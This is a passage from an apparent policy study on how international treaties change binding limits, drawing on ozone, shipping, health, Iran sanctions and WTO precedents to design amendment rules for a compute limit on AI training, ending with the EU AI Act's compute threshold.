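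Delay also mattered less for ozone limits than it would for compute limits. A tonne of a given CFC did no more damage in 1999 than in 1987, so an unchanged limit did not become weaker, and the parties could manage with seven rounds of adjustments in 28 years. If training efficiency triples every year, a compute limit reviewed every four years would loosen 81-fold between reviews. A treaty could instead schedule annual cuts and use adjustments only to correct the pace, much as the 1990 and 1992 decisions sped up a schedule already in the Protocol.

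### Consent given in advance

It may seem unfair to bind a state to a rule that it voted against. The usual defence is that the state agreed to the voting procedure when it ratified the treaty. Wiersema (2009), in *The New International Law Makers?*, describes how treaty bodies often adopt decisions without the consent of every party and without an opt-out for those that disagree. Adjustments have a firmer basis than many such decisions, because the Protocol states in advance that they bind all parties. (A US appeals court has nevertheless refused to enforce a different kind of decision under the Protocol as domestic law.)

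Overruling a state without an agreed procedure can disrupt later negotiations, as it did in the climate talks. Saudi Arabia blocked the adoption of voting rules before the first conference of the UN climate convention, which has relied on consensus ever since. In 2012 the chair of the annual conference declared an agreement over Russia's objections. The following year Russia held up one of the convention's working bodies for two weeks, demanding a discussion of how the parties made decisions. A compute treaty that left its voting rules for later, as Miotti's would, could face the same problem.

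Advance consent is also easier to defend when the majority must follow the rule it votes for. Gehring notes that countries often have symmetrical interests in major environmental problems, since all must take similar measures to enjoy similar benefits. The industrial countries that voted for a faster CFC phase-out had to give up CFCs too. Most parties to a compute treaty would have no training runs near the limit, so they could vote to lower it with little direct effect on themselves and leave the United States and China to bear the burden. These parties would share the danger from a badly controlled model, so they have a fair claim to some say. It is less clear that they should be able to outvote the states that bear nearly all the burden, though requiring a separate majority among host states would answer part of that objection.

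An outvoted state can also leave the Protocol, but it must give a year's notice. An adjustment normally becomes binding after six months, so even a state that gave notice at once would have to comply for about half a year. CFC producers could bear this, but an AI developer that had to stop a major training run for six months might fall permanently behind its rivals. Its government would probably weigh that risk before joining a compute treaty with similar rules.

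The Protocol lets a majority change only the numbers on a defined list, but does not limit how far it can change them. A state that ratified in 1988 had accepted a 50% cut in CFCs and was later bound to give them up entirely. Host states would want tighter bounds on changes to a compute limit. For example, the treaty could let a majority lower the limit by at most a factor of three in any year, and never below 10^22 FLOP. Such bounds would make it safer for a host state to accept being outvoted, but would also prevent the majority from responding fully to a sudden advance like the transformer, which improved efficiency roughly sevenfold.

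## Shipping and health rules: silence counted as consent

A state that loses a vote on an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol must comply or leave. The main treaties on shipping and health let a state refuse a change and remain a party if it objects by a deadline. Otherwise, the change binds it. This rule is called tacit acceptance.

Governments have used tacit acceptance to update shipping rules for about fifty years. It did not help them adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, because opponents stopped the proposal before the stage at which silence counts as consent. The health rules have a different weakness, which is that a country can opt out of amendments. The United States rejected a set of them in 2025, and they took effect without it.

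### How a change to MARPOL takes effect

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) has general articles and technical annexes. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers it. According to the IMO, the 108 parties to Annex VI, which covers air pollution, account for over 97% of the world's merchant tonnage.

South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) reproduces the amendment rules in Article 16. An annex amendment normally goes through four stages:

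| Stage | What can stop the change | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation to all parties | Nothing yet | 6 months |
| Vote on adoption | More than a third of the votes cast | One meeting |
| Period for objections | A third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage | 10 months |
| Wait before entry into force | Nothing, but any party can still refuse the change for itself | 6 months |

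MARPOL therefore has both a collective objection, which stops an amendment for everyone, and an individual opt-out, which exempts only the state that uses it. Under the ninety-day rule in the book's draft AI treaty, a single objection blocks an amendment for everyone.

The test based on the number of parties adds little to the adoption vote. If all 108 parties vote, adoption takes 72 votes, which leaves at most 36 against. Those 36 are exactly a third of the parties, so they could still stop the change by objecting. If 73 vote in favour, the 35 opponents can stop it under this test only if a state that voted for the change also objects. The tonnage test matters more, because a few states with large fleets can use it to defeat a change that nearly everyone else supports.

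Tacit acceptance is faster than the procedure it replaced, but the whole process still takes at least 22 months, 16 of them after adoption. If training efficiency tripled every year, a fixed compute limit would loosen about 7.5-fold over those 22 months.

### Why express acceptance failed

Early shipping treaties required express acceptance, under which an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. That share became harder to reach as more states joined. For example, a treaty that needed 15 ratifications to take effect would need 60 acceptances to be amended once it had 90 parties.

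Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973. None of the amendments received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*, so in 1974 governments adopted a new convention that incorporated them. A 1971 amendment to the treaty on oil pollution is also listed as not yet in force in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*.

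Governments had agreed to these changes when they adopted them, so the problem was probably inaction more than opposition. Under tacit acceptance, shipping amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The US Congress held up the IMF's 2010 reform for five years by failing to act. Counting silence as consent addresses that kind of delay directly but only partly, because a legislature can still fail to pass the law that would make companies comply.

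Most amendments to MARPOL's annexes are uncontroversial. One required ships to report their fuel use. Under the IMO resolution adopting it, parties would count as having accepted the amendment on 1 September 2017, and it would enter into force on 1 March 2018. Shipowners could plan for that date without tracking ratification in a hundred countries.

### The Net-Zero Framework

The Net-Zero Framework, a proposed amendment to Annex VI, would apply to ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of shipping's emissions. It would limit the greenhouse gases these ships emit per unit of energy, and the limit would tighten every year. A ship that exceeded it would have to use credits from cleaner ships or pay into an international fund.

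The framework resembles a compute treaty with scheduled cuts. A single adoption would start years of reductions, and the parties would review the system every five years. This avoids repeated votes but gives opponents a strong reason to win the first one.

In April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee voted to approve the draft. Approval requires only a simple majority, while adoption requires two-thirds of the parties voting. Support was already thinner than the result suggested, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a large shipping association. Many states abstained, and the United States did not attend.

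The committee planned to adopt the framework at a special session in October. A few days before it opened, the US government threatened countries that supported the framework with sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions on ships' crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025). TerraDaily reports that the US also threatened to bar ships registered in those countries from American ports and to consider sanctions on officials.

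The opponents aimed their threats at countries that voted in favour. This was the right stage to choose, because a change can be adopted only if enough governments support it in front of the state that is threatening them. After adoption, tacit acceptance makes it easier for a nervous government, which can let the change take effect by doing nothing.

### Two ways to stop the vote

At the October session, some states proposed switching the framework to express acceptance, which Article 16 allows if the meeting decides on it when it adopts the amendment. At least 72 of the 108 parties, with at least half the world's tonnage, would then have had to accept the framework formally, and it would have bound only those that did. This would have let 37 governments block the framework by not responding, whereas under tacit acceptance 36 must object to block a change by numbers alone.

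The switch would also have disrupted the timetable. The draft's fixed dates began soon after the 16 months that tacit acceptance would take. BIMCO warned that if ratification took longer, the start dates of some requirements might fall before the framework entered into force.

Article 16 does not specify the majority needed to require express acceptance. IMO committees normally decide by simple majority, so an amendment's opponents could argue that this was enough to impose the requirement, which might prevent the amendment from ever taking effect. A compute treaty that relied on tacit acceptance would need to specify the majority, perhaps by setting the same two-thirds threshold.

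The states never voted on the switch, because Saudi Arabia first called for a vote to adjourn the session for a year. Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed* reports that the motion passed on 17 October by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, and that Singapore helped lead the proposal. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* instead attributes the idea of adjourning to the IMO's secretariat.

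The count adds up to 127 states, but Annex VI has only 108 parties, so some of the states that voted on the adjournment had no right to vote on the framework itself. A simple majority of this larger group postponed a decision that belonged to the parties.

The framework would probably have failed anyway. Even if all 49 states that opposed the delay had been parties and had voted for adoption, 25 votes against would have defeated it. But an adjournment was easier to support than a rejection, because governments could vote for it without saying whether they wanted the framework. According to The Maritime Executive, many governments that had not declared a position voted to adjourn.

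Supporters also worried that after a narrow win, states with half the world's tonnage might still object during the following ten months. The adjournment held up three routine amendments in the same package, including one on an emission control area in the north-east Atlantic.

### The second postponement

Before the committee's next regular session, in spring 2026, the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that by September the framework had survived another round of talks largely intact. A working group met in November but did not agree on a text.

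Several delegations at the working group also argued that Annex VI could not contain mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Article 16 gives this argument some support because it requires an amendment to an annex to relate to the annex's substance. The IMO's legal division had advised that the parties could include the payments if they decided to. A compute treaty could face a similar dispute if its annex contained only a FLOP limit and a majority tried to add a tax on large training runs.

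The committee had reserved 4 December 2026 for reopening the special session and voting on adoption. On 30 November it extended its regular meeting to include that day, so there was no vote. Most countries, including China, Brazil, the EU and small island states, still supported the core of the framework, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). This shows that even a broad coalition can do little if it cannot bring a proposal to a successful vote.

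The meeting instead approved an outline for further talks that is weaker than the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. The outline replaces the framework's two sets of emissions targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. It also lets shipping companies invest in clean projects instead of paying into the fund, and because those investments could earn a return, a company might profit from missing its target.

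If governments choose this alternative, they will have to approve a text in April 2027 before they can adopt it in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. The rules could then enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, as WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* reports. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

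Tacit acceptance could not prevent these postponements, because the period for objections starts only when the parties adopt a change. To limit delays before adoption, a compute treaty could set a date by which the parties must vote on any proposal and allow only the states entitled to vote on it to postpone the vote. That would at least force opponents to reject the change openly, but supporters would still need enough votes to adopt it.

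### Shipowners' choice of flag

The tonnage test counts ships by the state that registers them, known as the flag state. Shipowners can often register their ships outside their own country. Greek owners, for example, control one of the world's largest fleets but register much of it abroad. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registers, which gives them far more power under the test than their economies would suggest.

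This gives shipowners some indirect influence over amendments. Suppose three flag states oppose a change and each has 17% of the world's tonnage. Together they have 51% and can block it. If owners move ships making up 2% of the world's tonnage from these states to one that supports the change, the three are left with 49% and can no longer block it, even though no government has changed its position. Owners can also put pressure on a flag state by threatening to take their ships, and the registration fees, elsewhere.

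The United States has a small merchant fleet, so its objection would have counted for little. Its threat to bar foreign ships from its ports was a way to influence states whose objections would have counted for more. A country that voted for the framework risked losing shipowners from its register if they needed to trade with the United States.

Counting flags is still useful because flag states are responsible for making their ships follow the rules. The test therefore shows whether the states that must enforce a change are willing to do so. A test based on where data centres are would have the same merit for compute, but it would let the United States block any change by itself, since it hosts well over half of the total.

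A shipowner who re-registers in a state that has opted out of a rule may still have to follow it in the ports of states that accepted it. Under Article 16 of MARPOL, a party that refuses an annex amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment, and under Article 5, parties must not treat non-parties' ships more favourably than their own. Port authorities can inspect foreign ships.

A training run has no equivalent of a port call, because the developer can finish it inside a single data centre. Other governments can act only afterwards, when the developer wants to sell them access to the model. If the developer keeps the model for its own research, they may never be able to act. An individual opt-out would therefore be worth more to a state that hosts developers than to one that registers ships.

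### The right to reject a health amendment

The International Health Regulations govern how states report and respond to disease outbreaks that could cross borders. They have 196 parties, including all 194 members of the World Health Organization (WHO), according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). When WHO's members adopt an amendment at their annual assembly, it binds every party that does not reject it in time. A party can also accept an amendment in part by making a reservation.

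Rejections, however many, do not stop an amendment from taking effect for other states. Under Article 61, in the version published by the World Health Assembly, a rejected amendment does not enter into force for the state that rejected it, and the old text continues to apply to that state.

In 2024 the members adopted a package of amendments by consensus. The package included a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". WHO notified the parties on 19 September 2024. Most of them had ten months from that date to reject the package, which was to take effect after twelve months.

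The United States rejected the WHO amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline (Reuters, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). The US government said that they violated American sovereignty (The Brussels Times, *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics*). WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" (Cullinan, *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on 'Inaccuracies'*, 2025). The US had announced in January that it was leaving WHO, but leaving would not necessarily have exempted it from the amendments, because a state can be a party to the regulations without being a member of WHO.

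A few other countries also rejected the amendments, according to the South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries. The amendments still came into force for most parties on 19 September 2025. By contrast, the Pandemic Agreement, a separate WHO treaty, binds only states that have ratified it.

The deadlines also differed between parties. Amendments from 2022 had shortened the time for rejecting future changes, but they did not apply to every state. According to WHO's notice, the states they did not cover had until 19 March 2026 to reject the 2024 package, which would not bind them until that September. If a compute treaty let states opt out of changes to its procedure, it could also have different deadlines for the same cut to the limit. Developers in a host state that kept the longer deadline would have an extra year to train under the old limit.

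### Collective objections and opt-outs compared

Take a compute treaty with forty parties, in which the United States hosts 75% of the computing power and China 15%. Assume that the parties have already adopted a lower limit. The two regimes' rules for objections would lead to different results:

| States that object in time | Under MARPOL's rule | Under the health regulations' rule |
|---|---|---|
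| United States | The cut fails for everyone | The cut binds all except the United States |
| China | The cut binds all except China | The cut binds all except China |
| Fourteen states with few data centres | The cut fails for everyone | The cut binds the other 26 |

If the United States objects, American developers keep the old limit under either rule. Under the health rule, the cut would still apply to the other 39 states, but it would cover only a quarter of the computing power. Unless China also opted out, it would have to hold its developers to the lower limit while American ones carried on under the old one. Under MARPOL's rule, China would avoid that disadvantage because the cut would not take effect for anyone.

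The opt-out works better for health because a state that improves its own disease surveillance benefits even if other states do not improve theirs. Its neighbours benefit too, and they lose little when a distant country refuses. Most of the benefit of a compute limit depends on acceptance by the few states where the largest training runs take place. A cut that binds only some states might still be useful as a standard that campaigners could ask a later American government to accept, but it would restrain few developers in the meantime.

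An opt-out also leaves a determined opponent in almost the same position as the Vienna Convention's default rule would, bound only by the changes it accepts. But tacit acceptance does bind governments that are too undecided, distracted or slow to object, and these may be most of the parties.

Under MARPOL, parties ordinarily have ten months to block a change collectively, but each can opt out for itself until the change enters into force six months later. If a compute agreement used the same rules, China could stay silent until the collective deadline had passed, then opt out just before a cut to the compute limit took effect. The United States would be bound by a cut it might have blocked had it known China would opt out. Each government would see this risk and might opt out as a precaution, even if it would have accepted the cut had the other done so too.

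The American rejection of the health amendments arrived so late that other parties had almost no time to respond. They had little reason to, since none was competing with the United States over disease reporting. In a compute treaty, drafters could give the remaining host states another thirty days to reconsider whenever one of them opted out, or let a cut take effect only if states with, say, 90% of the computing power remain bound by it. Either rule would reassure a state that it would not be left to comply alone. But in this example, the 90% threshold would give the United States and China each a veto, and the extra thirty days could cause one refusal to lead quickly to another.

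### Whether silence is consent

In 2026, the US objected to using tacit acceptance for the Net-Zero Framework, a procedure that assumes a state's support unless the state says otherwise. Its submission called the procedure "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue", according to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*.

Part of this complaint is hard to dismiss. A government may stay silent because it has too few experts to examine a long technical text in ten months, or because ministers are dealing with something else. Treating its silence as agreement is then a legal convenience. A small state without large data centres might let many changes to a compute treaty pass by staying silent, and later find that one of them affected its plans.

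The usual reply, as with the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, is that states accepted the procedure when they joined. BIMCO says tacit acceptance has been the IMO's norm for fifty years. Under MARPOL, a state can also vote against adoption, join a collective objection and, if both fail, refuse the change for itself. The Montreal Protocol does not let individual states refuse adjustments.

The reply is most convincing for changes that states expected when they joined. A government that ratified MARPOL could foresee revised limits on pollution. It is less clear that it could foresee an international fund that collects large sums from ships. For a compute treaty, a lower FLOP limit would be a predictable use of the procedure, especially if the treaty set a maximum size for each cut. Drafters would do better to require express acceptance for a ban on a type of research, since that would not be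 a predictable use.

A rule that treats a government's silence as consent may also bind a country before its parliament has voted. Germany's constitution requires legislation to approve the health amendments, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The cabinet adopted a bill only on 16 July 2025, three days before the deadline for rejecting the amendments, and it still had to go through the legislature.

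Under MARPOL, a party can give notice before an annex amendment enters into force that the amendment will bind it only after its express approval. This gives its parliament time to decide without delaying the amendment for other countries. If a compute agreement had the same rule, however, a host state could give this notice for every cut to the limit and never approve any of them. Its developers would keep the old limit, and the government would never have to reject the new one.

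## Iran sanctions: a measure that returned unless the Council voted otherwise

Under tacit acceptance, a change binds governments that stay silent, but only after enough governments have voted to adopt it. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, required no such vote to restore sanctions. If a participant in the deal complained of serious non-performance, the UN's earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue sanctions relief. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started this procedure in August 2025, and Russia and China could not win the vote needed to stop it. Russia and China have since denied that the sanctions returned and have blocked much of the enforcement work.

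Something similar had already happened at the World Trade Organization (WTO). No member can block a ruling on its own, but the United States has disabled the appeals body by blocking appointments to it.

### How the sanctions could return

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants in the deal were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously six days later, and United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the resolution. Its procedure for restoring sanctions, known as "snapback", has three steps:

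1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". It does not have to prove the claim.
2. The Council votes within 30 days on a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

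New UN sanctions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. Under snapback, the states that opposed sanctions had to meet the same requirements to continue sanctions relief. The United States, Britain or France could veto it even if the other fourteen members voted in favour. Abstentions also helped the side that wanted sanctions, because they didn't count towards the nine votes needed for relief.

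The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, but under paragraph 9 it would not expire then if the old sanctions had already returned.

### The votes of September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notice on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the expiry date. By then Iran had accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. South Korea, as Council president, introduced the required draft on 8 September.

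On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue sanctions relief. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for talks. This draft failed on 26 September, with every member voting as it had a week earlier, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September. They include asset freezes, an arms embargo and a ban on trade in missile technology.

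Neither draft came close to the nine votes it needed, so no permanent member had to use its veto. The reversed default still decided the outcome, because if France, Germany and the United Kingdom had had to propose the sanctions as a new measure, they would have had exactly the nine votes needed, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

### The dispute over whether the sanctions are in force

Russia, China and Iran make three main arguments against the snapback. The first is that the states behind it had broken the deal themselves. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Russia's representative claimed that the three European states had "stripped themselves of the right" to use snapback by violating the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. France replied that it had never violated its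 obligations. The second argument, which appears in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, is that a complaint must first go through the deal's own dispute procedure. The third is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry took the whole matter off the Council's agenda.

The argument about expiry depends on the other two. If the notice was valid, the sanctions returned in September and paragraph 9 prevented the resolution from expiring in October.

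The text favours the Europeans on procedure, since paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to settle disputes through the deal. It is less clear whether a state that has broken the deal can still use snapback. The resolution doesn't rule this out, but under a general principle a state should not benefit from an agreement it has itself broken. The question had come up in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. In its submission to the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution gave it "a fixed right" because the text names it as a participant. Most Council members, including Britain and France, disagreed, and the attempt failed. The three European states were in a stronger position in 2025 because they had never left the deal.

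No court appears to have ruled on any of this. Iran was still writing to the UN on 2 December 2026 that the resolution had expired, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

### Enforcement since the snapback

The old resolutions had created a sanctions committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told RFE/RL (2025) just after the September votes that he would judge the snapback by whether the United States and the Europeans could recreate the panel.

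The Secretariat proposed eight experts for the panel in April 2026, and Russia and China rejected them all, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven Council members supported it. The committee survived because, unlike the panel, it has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes. But it has no chair and has been unable to work. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says the same two states also opposed updates to the sanctions list and a draft report on the committee's activities.

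| Step | What it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the sanctions | No vote | Took effect, in the majority's view |
| Meetings on Iran in 2026 | Nine votes, with no veto over procedure | Went ahead |
| Committee chair, reports and list updates | Consensus | Blocked |
| Approval of the panel's experts | Consensus | Blocked |
| Extension of the panel's mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed |

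Russia and China opposed each of these steps but stopped only those that needed their agreement. When they objected to holding meetings on Iran in March and October 2026, they lost by eleven votes to two. The dispute also spread to the appointment of chairs for the Council's other subsidiary bodies, which members could not agree on in 2026. Pakistan suggested handling those appointments separately.

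Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member, with or without a panel, but finding out who breaks them is difficult in practice. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, alleged that Russia had sent fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. He said that independent experts should investigate such transfers and that Washington would form its own panel, but he didn't say how it would work. One precedent is the monitoring team that several governments set up after Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024. Like the export controls that states adopted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, such a team can work without Russia's consent, but it can't require Russia to cooperate.

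The snapback gave willing governments a legal basis for restoring sanctions, and the European Union did so within days. It could not make Russia or China apply them, or get inspectors back into Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on nuclear sites, so the snapback did not cause the loss of access. In October 2026 the agency could inspect only the Bushehr power plant, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026).

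### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

Before 1995, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every government agreed to adopt it, so the losing government could block it. The WTO's founding agreements reversed this. Members now adopt a panel's report automatically unless they all agree to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. Rejection almost never happens, because the government that won would have to agree to it.

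Either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members serving four-year terms, with three hearing each case. Appointments need the consensus of all WTO members, because the drafters did not reverse the default for them. The United States blocked the reappointment of one member in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear new appeals.

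This has also weakened reverse consensus, because members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can now appeal to a body that doesn't function, so the ruling never takes effect. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. The European Union, China and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

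The WTO case also supports the idea that opponents move to whichever step still needs agreement, though less clearly than the Iran case. The United States wanted binding rulings when governments negotiated the WTO, and it accepted reverse consensus for two decades. Its complaint was mainly about the Appellate Body, which it accused of missing deadlines and inventing obligations that members had never accepted. It may therefore have blocked appointments more to attack the institution than to escape particular rulings. Either way, any losing government can now avoid a ruling by appealing.

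Drafters could make some of these steps harder to block. They could let an official stay in office until a successor takes over, and let a panel's mandate continue until the parties vote to end it. In the Iran case, a similar mandate rule would have saved the panel's mandate from the veto, but Russia and China could still have refused to approve any experts. The rule also would not have stopped them from denying that the sanctions existed, because that requires no vote.

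### Two clauses for a compute limit

A compute treaty could reverse the default for scheduled cuts, emergency cuts or both. Suppose the drafters added these clauses to the treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which the Council can act only if the United States and China agree:

- **Scheduled cut:** On 1 January each year the compute limit falls to a third of its previous level, unless the Council votes beforehand to keep it.
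- **Emergency cut:** If the Director-General lowers the limit in an emergency, the lower limit stays in force until the Council votes to lift it.

Each state would keep its veto, but only over a decision to stop the scheduled cut, so the cut would go ahead if either state wanted it.

The emergency clause would replace the draft's thirty-day lapse, so either state could keep an emergency cut in force for as long as it liked.

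If the lesson from Iran and the WTO holds, a state that disliked emergency cuts would target the Director-General's post. It could refuse to agree on a successor when the term ended, and there would be no more emergency cuts while the post was empty. Letting the incumbent stay on, or having a deputy take over, would prevent that. The scheduled clause is harder to obstruct because no official has to start it, but a host state could still keep inspectors out of its data centres or fail to change its domestic law.

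The treaty would also need a rule for training runs already under way. Resolution 2231 protected contracts that companies had signed with Iran before the sanctions returned, as long as the contracts complied with the deal. A similar exemption would be risky for scheduled cuts, because developers would know the date and could start large runs just before it. It would do less harm for emergency cuts, because developers would have little warning.

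Finally, the treaty should settle who decides whether a cut is valid. Russia and China could keep disputing the snapback partly because no court had the job of ruling on it. Drafters could give that job to a tribunal, but they would have to appoint its members before any dispute arose and keep them in office until they were replaced. Otherwise, the tribunal might lose the members it needs to hear cases, as the WTO's Appellate Body did after the United States blocked appointments.

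### When the default is wrong

A reversed default protects against deadlock, but it can also make a mistake hard to correct. The scheduled clause assumes that training efficiency triples every year, while the estimate discussed earlier ranges from a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. After three automatic cuts, the limit would be one twenty-seventh of its original level. If efficiency had grown by a factor of 1.8 a year, developers within the limit could reach only about a fifth of the effective compute that the treaty first allowed. At 5.3, they could reach five and a half times the original amount.

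Either state could veto a pause if the cuts were too deep, or a faster schedule if they were too small. The reversal helps only to the extent that the drafters guessed correctly about efficiency, so the treaty would need an easier way to revise the rate than the Council's ordinary vote.

An emergency cut can also rest on a mistaken finding. The Technical Body might report that a new method needs only a third of the usual operations, and other researchers might later fail to reproduce the result. If one state's developers had just finished their largest run while its rival's were still waiting to start theirs, that state would have little reason to lift the cut. A better clause would probably end the cut after six months unless the Technical Body published new evidence for it. That would protect the cut from a veto without letting one state prolong a mistake for its own advantage.

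There is still a good argument for making the stricter outcome the default, at least for a few months. A developer can carry out a delayed training run later, but nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. The argument weakens as the delay grows, especially if developers outside the treaty keep training larger models.

### Why a host state might refuse

Russia and China voted for snapback in 2015, and Russia's representative praised the "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements. The two countries gave up little by agreeing to the procedure, because the sanctions would fall on Iran. Iran accepted it in return for sanctions relief and warned that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments under the deal. At the WTO, the United States supported reverse consensus when it expected to bring many cases and was tired of other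 governments blocking rulings in its favour.

A host state would have to expect much of the burden of a compute limit to fall on itself. The United States would be agreeing in advance to let China, by withholding a single vote, hold American developers to a cut that Washington opposed. Resolution 2231 had an end date, and its paragraph 27 stated that the deal set no precedent for other countries. Host states would probably want similar limits, such as a clause that covers only three annual cuts and then needs renewal. But the renewal would be subject to a veto, so a state that wanted the cuts to stop could wait and then block it.

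Washington might find the terms more acceptable because China would be under the same constraint. A government that feared its rival's next model more than it valued its own might accept automatic cuts that its rival could not veto either. It would also want to know that the rival was obeying them, but since 2025 Russia and China have shown that permanent members can reject an automatic measure and then keep the UN from investigating compliance.

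## How a revised limit reaches a company in the European Union and the United States

When the parties to a treaty lower a compute limit, each host state still has to make its developers comply. The European Union's AI Act already applies a compute threshold directly to developers, and the European Commission can change that threshold within months unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The United States has no comparable federal law. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to treat one kind of decision under the Montreal Protocol as law, so a new compute limit might not affect American companies until Congress or a regulator acted.

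### What the European threshold does

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. It classifies a model with such capabilities as posing a "systemic risk". The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

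A developer that crosses the threshold takes on legal duties, but the training run remains legal. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, test it against deliberate misuse, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). A company that does all this may train a model with 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. The EU would need a new law to enforce a treaty that prohibited runs above 10^24 FLOP, though it could reuse the method for revising the threshold.

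Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss requiring notice earlier, when a developer commits resources to the main training run. Early notice would matter much more if crossing the threshold were prohibited, because an inspector notified two weeks afterward could no longer prevent the violation.

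The developer may also try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. This right makes an outdated threshold less harmful, since a company with a harmless model has a way to avoid the duties. The same right would be risky in a treaty if each host state judged its own developers' claims. A government that had lost a vote on the limit could then loosen it by accepting those claims for individual training runs.

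The Act applies to companies that supply models in the EU, wherever they are based, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. An American developer with European customers must therefore comply, even though its government never agreed to the threshold. But the developer can avoid the duties by keeping a model off the European market, and the Act generally does not cover a model it trains and uses only in the United States.

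The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, which it might be willing to pay if breaking the rules put it far ahead of its rivals. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which would probably worry a large company more. However, the Commission's AI Office prefers to try settling problems through technical discussions with developers first.

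The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, which gives it some protection against developers that withhold technical information. A 2026 implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires each decision demanding access to specify the technical means of access and a deadline.

### How the Commission can change the number

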